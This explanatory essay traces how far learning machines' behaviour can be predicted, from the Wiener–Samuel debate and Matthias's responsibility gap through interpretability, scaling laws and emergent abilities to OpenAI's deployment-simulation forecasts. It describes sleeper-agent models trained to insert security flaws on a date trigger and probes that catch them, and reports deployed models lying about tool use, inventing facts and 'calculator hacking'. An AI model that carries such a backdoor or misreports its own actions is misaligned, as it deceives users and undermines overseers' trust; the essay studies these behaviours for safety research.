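and picks the move that leads to the higher score. One move would put it a piece ahead but leave it with two fewer moves than its opponent. Another would leave the pieces level but give it three more moves. If a is 5 and b is 0.5, the scores are 4 and 1.5, so the program takes the piece. Suppose it then loses many games in which it was short of moves, and adjusts a to 3 and b to 1. The scores are now 1 and 3, and it makes the other move. The programmer wrote the formula and the procedure for adjusting it, but never typed in the 3 or the 1.

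Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, concluded that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who make them. He reported that the machines' tactics could be quite unforeseen, although the machines chose from a fixed list of features. He rejected the common view that a machine can produce only what people put into it.

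Wiener conceded that we may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does sooner or later, but he worried that we might understand it too late, because machines act so much faster than people can think. For him, useful prediction meant foreseeing a harmful result in time to prevent it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt because it makes unsaleable bottles for six months before he learns that he should have stopped it.

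Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the abridged text on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine "is not a genie" and that, unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

This need not contradict Wiener, because "put in" has two meanings. The final values of a and b follow from the rules and the games played, so in one sense Samuel had put them in. But he had not done so knowingly, since he had to run the program to find them out. Similarly, the theorems of geometry follow from its axioms, yet mathematicians still spend years discovering them.

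Samuel's reply was about where a machine's aims come from, and Wiener could have accepted most of it. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked for. Wiener's advice was to be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one "which we really desire", and this matters more if the machine has no other purpose. Samuel's argument works well for checkers, where the programmer can state the aim exactly, but the aim of a war is much harder to state. Wiener feared that someone might train a machine on war games with badly chosen rules for victory, and that it would win on points while destroying the country it was supposed to defend.

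Wiener's description of the checkers program also shows that people could have foreseen a weakness in its play from its design, without predicting individual moves. He explained that it was clumsy near the end of a game because it used the same strategy at every stage, although a nearly empty board calls for a different one.

Neither Samuel nor Wiener persuaded the other. In draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's later worries as an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought that events had largely shown them to be unjustified. But the view that a computer does only what its programmer tells it had been losing support. Good wrote in 1962 that this cliché had helped explain computers to beginners but was becoming less convincing now that programs played checkers and proved theorems.

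### Matthias's responsibility gap

If a machine's maker can't predict what it will learn, it may seem unfair to blame the maker for what it does. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, turned this thought into an argument. One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and keeps adjusting itself to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The argument, with its steps written out, runs:

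1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Having enough control requires being able to predict what the machine will do.
3. The makers and operators of a machine that learns in use cannot, in principle, predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. So they are not responsible for what it does.
5. Nobody else is responsible either, so nobody is.

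The third step is strongest for machines that keep learning after they are sold. The lift's behaviour depends on who has been riding in it, which its manufacturer does not know. Matthias says that programmers transfer part of their control to the machine's surroundings. The designer also has to permit some mistakes, because the machine learns by trial and error. Even from a proof that the lifts will eventually approach the shortest average waiting time, the executive could not work out how long he will wait today.

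The words "in principle" are too strong, though. If the manufacturer had recorded every button press, it could run a copy of the system and reproduce the state it was in that morning. The manufacturer lacks the information and time to do this. The example also has little to do with advanced AI, since the lift controller is a narrow system that can only run a lift.

Matthias anticipates the reply that manufacturers can make statistical predictions. He answers that even if 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. But responsibility rarely depends on a guarantee. A restaurant owner who leaves chicken in the sun all afternoon cannot predict which customer will fall ill, and nobody thinks this excuses him.

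The lift maker could likewise have foreseen that a system built to reduce *average* waiting time might occasionally make one person wait a very long time. A few lines of ordinary code could send a lift to any call that had gone unanswered for five minutes. If the maker left them out, the executive can blame it for that omission without claiming that it should have predicted his long wait that morning. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings. He treats that responsibility as a separate matter, but it may be most of what an injured customer wants to establish.

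### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, give a broader version of this reply. They point out that the law already deals with cases where nobody controlled the cause of the damage. Parents can be liable for what their children break, owners for what their pets do, and companies for harm from their products, partly because those who profit from an activity should bear its costs. Society has to identify the possible kinds of damage, decide which risks are acceptable and determine who pays, but it can do this without predicting any particular act.

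They don't think that the mathematics of learning can provide the certainty Matthias asks for. One well-known framework, *probably approximately correct* learning, aims at promises of the form:

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε and δ both set to 0.01, the guarantee is at least a 99 per cent chance that the learned rule will be wrong in no more than one case in a hundred. Some kinds of rule provably can't be learned to this standard in a reasonable time, and the guarantee holds only if the training examples come from the same source as the cases the rule meets in use. It also counts all errors equally. A household robot that drops one cup in a hundred has the same error rate as one that drops one baby in a hundred, so the maker needs to consider what the errors could be as well as how many there will be.

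Marino and Tamburrini accept that they address legal liability rather than moral blame. In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) describe a proposal that goes further by holding people morally responsible if they use an autonomous machine knowing that something may go wrong. They object that a tourist who knows she might be mugged is not responsible for being mugged.

The objection shows that knowing about a risk is not enough to make someone responsible. But the tourist risks her own safety and a mugger is to blame, whereas a machine's maker exposes other people to a risk that it created and profits from. The maker may also know much more specifically what could go wrong. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. Nobody could have predicted whether or when this would happen, but anyone who sells a heavy toy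 that teaches itself new ways of walking should ask how fast it might move near children.

There will still be harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and Matthias may be right that nobody is to blame for them. As he says himself, society treats some accidents with ordinary machines the same way and shares the cost through taxes and insurance. His argument therefore shows that learning machines may cause more blameless accidents, but not that their makers are never responsible.

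### Grown, not designed

Matthias described the programmer as gradually turning from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". Companies that build large neural networks now commonly use similar language. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that generative AI systems are grown more than they are built. He compared training them to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but do not determine the resulting structure.

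The comparison is fair for the weights, but developers make many choices, and each leaves something for training to determine.

| What developers choose | What training settles |
|---|---|
| Architecture: the number of layers and how they connect | What each part of the network comes to respond to |
| Data: which texts and images, and in what proportions | Which of the patterns in them the network picks up |
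| Objective: for example, predicting the next token | The method the network uses to achieve it, including any shortcuts |
| Later training: which answers to reward or penalise | How far the lesson extends to cases that were not in the training |

Nobody wrote a neural network's weights, and the weights determine how it behaves, so it is roughly right that nobody wrote its behaviour. The further conclusion that nobody can predict its behaviour doesn't follow. Farmers did not design the wheat plant, but they know when it will be ready to harvest. Writing a program also doesn't guarantee that its author can predict what it will do. A person can write every line of a program that stops only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and still not know whether it will stop.

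Farmers can predict their harvests because they have seen many earlier ones, and AI developers have similar experience. Before training a network, they can often forecast its average error from its size and the amount of training data. They can also run experiments to see how changing the data alters behaviour. These forecasts are weakest where a new network differs from all earlier ones. If an engineer had designed the network's internal workings, they might predict better in these cases by consulting the design. With a trained network, the closest equivalent is reading its weights.

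### What it would mean to read the weights

A network's owners can print all of its weights. In the toy checkers program, the two weights would be enough to show what the program learned. A person who sees that a is 3 and b is 1 knows that the program will give up a piece for four extra moves. But a language model has billions of weights, and none of them is labeled with its meaning.

Matthias thought that the only way to find out what a neural network had learned was to test it from the outside. Researchers in *interpretability* try to learn more by working out what the numbers inside a network represent. Their findings help with prediction only if we can use them to predict some of the network's behavior without running it on every input we care about.

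*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how the methods developed, including an early one called *probing*. Researchers record the numbers that a network's units produce as it processes many sentences. They then train a small separate program, the probe, to use those numbers to predict some property of each sentence, such as whether a particular word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it, and a powerful probe may have computed the answer itself.

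*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save one component's output. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and replace the same component's output with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component helps to carry the fact. By repeating this across a network, researchers traced the recall of facts largely to certain blocks in the middle layers, and used this finding to edit individual facts.

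### Sparse features and circuits

Reading a network unit by unit rarely works, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Suppose that two units both rise when the text is in French, but that legal language makes the first rise and the second fall. French then corresponds to the direction (1, 1) and legal language to (1, −1). If the units read 3 and 1, neither number means much on its own, but

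(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

so the text is strongly French and somewhat legal.

In a real network, nobody knows the directions beforehand, and there are many more of them than there are units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, much wider network that researchers train to find them. It approximates the readings x of the first network as a sum of directions d(i), each multiplied by a strength f(i), and its training typically minimises

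(error in reconstructing x)² + λ × (sum of all the strengths)

The second term, weighted by λ, pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few directions explain any one reading. Researchers call these directions *features* and label each one by looking at the texts in which it is strong. The labels are human guesses, and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no label.

A *circuit* is a group of components that together carry out a recognisable procedure. The best-known example is the *induction head*, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. One component marks each token with the token that came before it. A later component uses these marks to find the token that followed the current one last time, and raises that token's score.

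Someone who knows this procedure can predict behaviour on text that nobody has tried. If a story introduces a character with the invented name Zorvik Plint, and the word "Zorvik" appears again, the circuit will make "Plint" more likely as the next word, even though neither word was in the training data. Other parts of the network may outweigh this effect, for instance if the story has said that Zorvik changed his surname.

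Kendiukhov reports that Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models in 2022 and found that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed at the same time as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The measured benefit rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 *nats*. A gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability that a model gives to the correct token by about 1.5 on average. Someone who saw the circuit forming could therefore have predicted the improvement, but this is only one circuit, and its job is fairly simple.

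### Tests of whether internal findings predict behaviour

Researchers use *circuit tracing* to look for the procedure behind a particular answer. They replace parts of a network with a more readable substitute built from sparse features, then draw a graph of which features strengthen or weaken others in producing the next token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used the method on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the graph suggested that it had used features for Texas as an intermediate step.

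If the model really goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, replacing the Texas features with those for California should make it answer Sacramento, and it did. A model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to change its answer in this way.

The test supports the explanation for that prompt, but it is much weaker evidence about the model as a whole. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic also said that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind prompts of a few dozen words. Wiener's complaint about time applies here, because an agent could finish thousands of tasks while someone worked out how it had done the first.

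Probes are fast enough to avoid this delay. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested some on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on cue. One kind wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. To build a probe, the researchers recorded the model's internal readings as it processed a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer yes, and again with the answer no. The difference between the two readings gave a direction d, and the probe scored new prompts by how far the readings x lay along it:

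score = d(1)x(1) + d(2)x(2) + … + d(n)x(n)

The researchers built the probe without using any examples of the bad behaviour or its trigger. Even so, given one random prompt on which the model would misbehave and one on which it would not, the probe scored the first higher more than 99 times in 100.

This is one of the clearest cases of a signal inside a network predicting behaviour that the predictor had not been shown. The main doubt is whether the method would work on a model that came to misbehave without anyone intending it. The researchers warned that training a model to have a hidden trigger might make the signal unusually easy to find, and that such a model might not resemble one that became deceptive on its own.

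Even a very good probe would raise many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. Suppose a model misbehaves on 100 requests in a million, and a probe catches 99 of these but flags 1 per cent of the harmless requests. The probe would raise about 10,100 alarms, of which roughly one in a hundred would be real. An operator might accept this if each alarm only sends the request to a second check, but not if each alarm shuts the service down.

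## Predicting what a network will be able to do before it is trained

Researchers can probe a network or trace its circuits only once it exists. But a company has to decide before training whether a run is worth months of work and many expensive chips, and a government worried about dangerous abilities wants to know about them before a network has them. To make such early predictions, developers rely on *scaling laws*, formulas that they fit to many small training runs and use to predict the result of a large one.

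### A formula for the average error

The formulas predict a network's *loss*, which measures how badly it guesses the next token. Developers calculate the loss by taking the probability the network gave to each actual next token in a long text, then averaging the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. The loss would be 0 if the network always gave the correct token a probability of 1, and about 1.95 if it always gave that token a probability of one in seven.

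Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and proposed what is probably still the most popular formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure how a stranger's sentence will continue.
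- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights. It shrinks as the network grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.
- A, B, E, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later re-estimated the constants from the same experiments:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

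For a network with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the second term is 0.081 and the third is 0.075, so the predicted loss is 1.97. Unlimited weights and text would lower it only to 1.82. Halving the distance to that floor takes about fifty times as much computing, even if the developer divides that computing between weights and text in the best proportion.

Hoffmann and colleagues built a network of exactly this size and called it Chinchilla. An earlier model, Gopher, had used a similar amount of computing, with four times as many weights but only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00, so Chinchilla should have been better despite being much smaller, and it did beat Gopher on a large range of tests. The formula was based on runs with at most about 16 billion weights, so it had correctly predicted which of two much larger models would be better.

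In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected an earlier law from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They reported that a developer with ten times the computing power who followed the 2020 advice would have used 5.5 times as many weights but only 1.8 times as much text. They found that both should grow equally, by a little over three times. In the meantime, companies had trained several very large models on too little text. The 2020 paper did identify a limit to its own formulas. Two of them contradict each other far beyond the sizes it studied, and the paper included a warning that its predictions would probably fail before that point.

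### The forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss with the formula

L(C) = a × C^b + c

where C is the amount of computing, c is the floor and b is negative, so that the loss falls as C grows. OpenAI fitted the curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and it used no partial results from GPT-4 itself. It measured the loss on its own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss closely matched the prediction.

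OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write code, an ability that people care about more directly. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model passes one if the code it writes works. Before GPT-4's training finished, OpenAI registered predictions of how often it would pass, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

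OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because its method needed problems that every smaller model could solve at least occasionally. Those 15 would have been the best test of whether anyone can foresee a new ability. OpenAI also admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible when someone made it, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

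Outsiders could not check any of this because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and computing secret. They can test the method only on models whose makers publish these details. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They tried to predict how often the version trained with the most computing would solve 128 school mathematics problems, based on the results of versions trained with less. The forecasts became reliable only when those versions included some trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's computing. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding performance from models trained with about a thousandth of its computing, but the company chose which forecasts to publish.

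### Several curves through the same points

A scaling law can fit the small runs well and still give a poor forecast, because different curves can fit the same points. The formula predicts a loss of 1.92 for Chinchilla with the original constants and 1.97 with the corrected ones. That gap is about twice the predicted difference between Chinchilla and Gopher, although both versions rank Chinchilla first. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error mainly to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The program had also produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

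Even careful curve fitting can leave predictions for larger training runs very uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the one from the standard method. When extended to runs 300 times larger than any in the set, the curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the amount of computing predicted to reach a given loss. Imperfect fitting caused some of this spread, but in an artificial example, even two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit differed by a factor of 75.

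These factors sound worse than the disagreement about the loss itself because the curves are so flat near the floor that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in computing. A factor of 14 is still a serious error for a company about to pay for the computing. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the full range of predictions from all the good fits, and they give a method for calculating it.

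The small runs can also be misleading. Before training, developers choose settings such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that small networks are very sensitive to these choices. When they tried 4 combinations of settings for each network size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations they found a law that gave poor forecasts, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also warn that extending the curve far beyond the data compounds small errors.

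### Emergent abilities

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, we could not tell whether a network will be able to add. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA did not improve sharply until it reached 68 billion.

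People have also misjudged why a model fails. In another test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's later model PaLM had a similar design but three times as many weights, and it did clearly better than chance.

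*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation for many of the jumps: the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and the grader gives no credit unless all ten are right. If a network gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

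| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The right-hand column barely changes for a long time and then rises rapidly. In the left-hand column, the improvement from 0.8 to 0.95 looks like steady progress, but it raises exact success from 11 to 60 per cent. Quanta Magazine reports that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found this pattern in addition problems. As models grew, they got more and more digits right, long before they got whole sums right.

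Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. They found sudden jumps on classification tasks too, where a model only has to pick a label and partial credit makes no sense. They also measured the loss on six of the tasks and saw it improve smoothly while the scores stayed flat, but they could not use the loss to predict when the scores would jump.

Later studies partly support both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on some tasks performance starts to improve only once the loss falls below a threshold. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), this happens even with smooth measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of networks, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported cases, since researchers have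 also seen sharp changes in smooth measures during a single training run.

A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if it can be converted back into the result people want. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on a word-unscrambling task and found that a smooth measure of how close each answer came to the right one did not predict well how many answers were exactly right.

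Even when a forecast of accuracy per token can in principle be converted into a forecast of accuracy on whole answers, small errors can become large ones. On answers of a hundred tokens, a network that gets each token right 98 per cent of the time succeeds on 13 per cent of answers, and one that gets each right 99 per cent of the time succeeds on 37 per cent. An error of one percentage point per token therefore changes the forecast for whole answers by nearly a factor of three. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo may be right that many abilities grow gradually, but developers may still be surprised by when those abilities become useful.

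### How many tasks follow a curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study and finds that on 18 of them, or 39 per cent, performance followed a smooth, predictable curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a clear trend.

The figure of 39 per cent would probably change with other models and tests. Two studies used the same test of common sense, but performance rose and fell in one and followed a clean curve in the other. The second study offered more answer choices, among other differences. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models had losses that were too similar. Lourie, Hu and Cho also suggest that better methods may overcome some of these difficulties. But a developer cannot assume that performance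 on a new task will be predictable.

The training text also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared networks trained on two collections of text and found that which collection looked better could depend on the text they used to measure the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that networks trained on the same text have about the same abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size or design. This lets researchers compare designs with little computation. Lourie, Cho and colleagues used small networks to decide where to put the layers that keep a network's internal numbers in a steady range, a question that had taken the field years to settle.

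But we can know that two networks will have the same abilities without knowing what those abilities will be. The comparison also works only if both networks train on the same text, and developers change their training text from one generation to the next. Nguyen similarly argues that regularities in deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity that pulls an apple to the ground also keeps the Moon in orbit.

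### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Scaling laws for loss describe pre-training. According to OpenAI, GPT-4's exam results came mainly from this stage and hardly changed when the model was trained further on people's ratings. Reinforcement learning has since become more important. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes reasoning models that shifted from following procedures to planning strategies because of much more reinforcement learning and more searching for answers.

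The formula for loss has no term for rewards, so developers need a separate forecast for reinforcement learning. At this stage, a network can learn from a problem only if at least one of its attempts earns a reward. For example, if two networks each make 100 attempts at a problem, one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average has only a 1 per cent chance of any success, while one that succeeds once in 100 tries has a 63 per cent chance. Both would score close to zero on an ordinary test, but only the second could readily improve.

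Users can also change a model's abilities without altering its weights, by giving it more time or more attempts. Software that checks answers could raise the second network's success rate from 1 per cent to 63 per cent by letting it try 100 times. The number of attempts also affects how easy it is to forecast success. In the Pythia experiments, the lower-compute models used for forecasting had to be closer to the target's computing when the forecast was for 10,000 attempts at each problem than when it was for one. The software around a model also affects what it can do, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A forecast of what a network will be able to do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much computing people will use on each task and what tools the network will have.

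### Forecasts from outside the laboratories

People without access to a company's small training runs can still extend the trend in published results. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its *time horizon*. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in August 2025). The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

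Extrapolating the long trend from GPT-5 would have given a horizon of about 7 hours six months later, while the recent trend would have given nearly 15. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. That is closer to the recent trend, but the comparison is rough because METR corrected its method in March and lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

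After that, the measurements became much less useful. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Testers need enough tasks that a model fails to find the length at which it succeeds half the time, and METR's set has too few long ones. METR's figures therefore can't show whether the trend has sped up or slowed down since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, says that other leading tests also often become too easy within two years.

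Asking experts is the main alternative. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts as well as *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reported that the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but the institute concluded in another 2026 report that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

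Expert forecasts have also changed quickly. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Rewording the question could move the answer by 10 to 15 years. They add that because so few forecast dates have arrived, there is little evidence about which methods or forecasters to trust.

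The recent trend in time horizons has so far been a better guide than the median expert, but the two address different questions. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one working month takes about 3.4 doublings, or ten months on the recent trend and 22 on the long one. A model with a one-month horizon would still fail half of the tasks of that length. The institute's definition of AGI requires a machine to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the METR trend could continue for years and the panel could still be right.

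### An index and a particular ability

Forecasts are most accurate when they predict a combined score. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best score would reach about 166 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out that month and scored 167.

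A combined score is easier to predict partly because errors cancel. If a forecaster is typically wrong by 10 points on each of 40 tests, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the average will be about 1.6 points. The errors cancel less if they have a common cause, such as a new training method that improves all 40 scores.

The index could not be used to predict results on individual tests. Someone who knew in March 2026 exactly how high the index would be in September could not have worked out from that number that Astra would need fewer moves than people on ARC-AGI-3, or that Astra would rank below its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's test of workplace tasks.

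## Predicting how often a finished model will misbehave in ordinary use

Once a network has finished training, its developer can test it directly instead of extrapolating from smaller ones. Most safety tests use prompts that people wrote or collected because they tend to cause trouble. These tests are good at finding weaknesses but poor at measuring how often users will run into them. A model that answers 8 per cent of deliberately difficult prompts badly might give ordinary users a bad answer once in a thousand conversations or once in a million. Predicting how many refunds in a thousand a shop's AI agent will get wrong requires test cases that resemble the agent's real work.

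### Replaying old conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot has millions of realistic test cases in its records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI, where they work, uses them. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
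2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of known kinds.
4. Have another model grade the replies for every kind on the list. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. Freeze the forecast. If the company releases the new model, grade a sample of its real conversations in the same way and compare.

For example, a user may have asked the old model to look up a train time. The new model gets the same request, and the grader checks whether the new model falsely claims to have looked it up.

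The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. All were uncommon. In GPT-5.4, the latest of the four, each kind occurred between 2 and 322 times per 100,000 replies.

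Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made without knowledge of the results. The researchers reconstructed those for the earlier models after the results were in. They registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered the final set on 20 April. By then GPT-5.4 was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

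The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both covered nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, for 27 cases in total. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent), and the older tests did so in 7 (54 per cent).

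This comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had scored zero, so the tests couldn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the older tests 7 times out of 10. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16 times.

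The rate itself is harder to forecast accurately. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate in the previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
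| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

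Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption, and it did not. They scored each forecast p by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of bad replies among the N that they graded, and lower scores are better. Averaged over the 20 kinds, the simulation scored slightly worse than the previous model's rates. The test of whether it was better gave p = 0.66, which means that two equally good methods would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

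The score gives most weight to common behaviours, penalising a factor-of-two error about a hundred times as heavily for something that happens 300 times in 100,000 as for something that happens 3 times, so a few behaviours largely decided the outcome. The simulation's loss on made-up facts offset its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The simulation was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9, where the smaller changes made the old rate very hard to beat.

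OpenAI's researchers designed the method, one of its models graded the replies, and outsiders can't repeat the study because the company holds the conversations. The company also has an interest in showing that it can foresee its products' faults. But Williams and colleagues published the failed prediction, and they corrected a copying error that had made their method look better than it was. They also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data.

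The comparison after release can't reveal every mistake, because the same grader marks both the simulated and the real replies. If it doesn't recognise a certain kind of lie, it will miss that lie in both, and the forecast will look accurate.

### A forecast that was twenty times too low

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents the answer as if it came from a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that their search of simulated replies would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better forecast.

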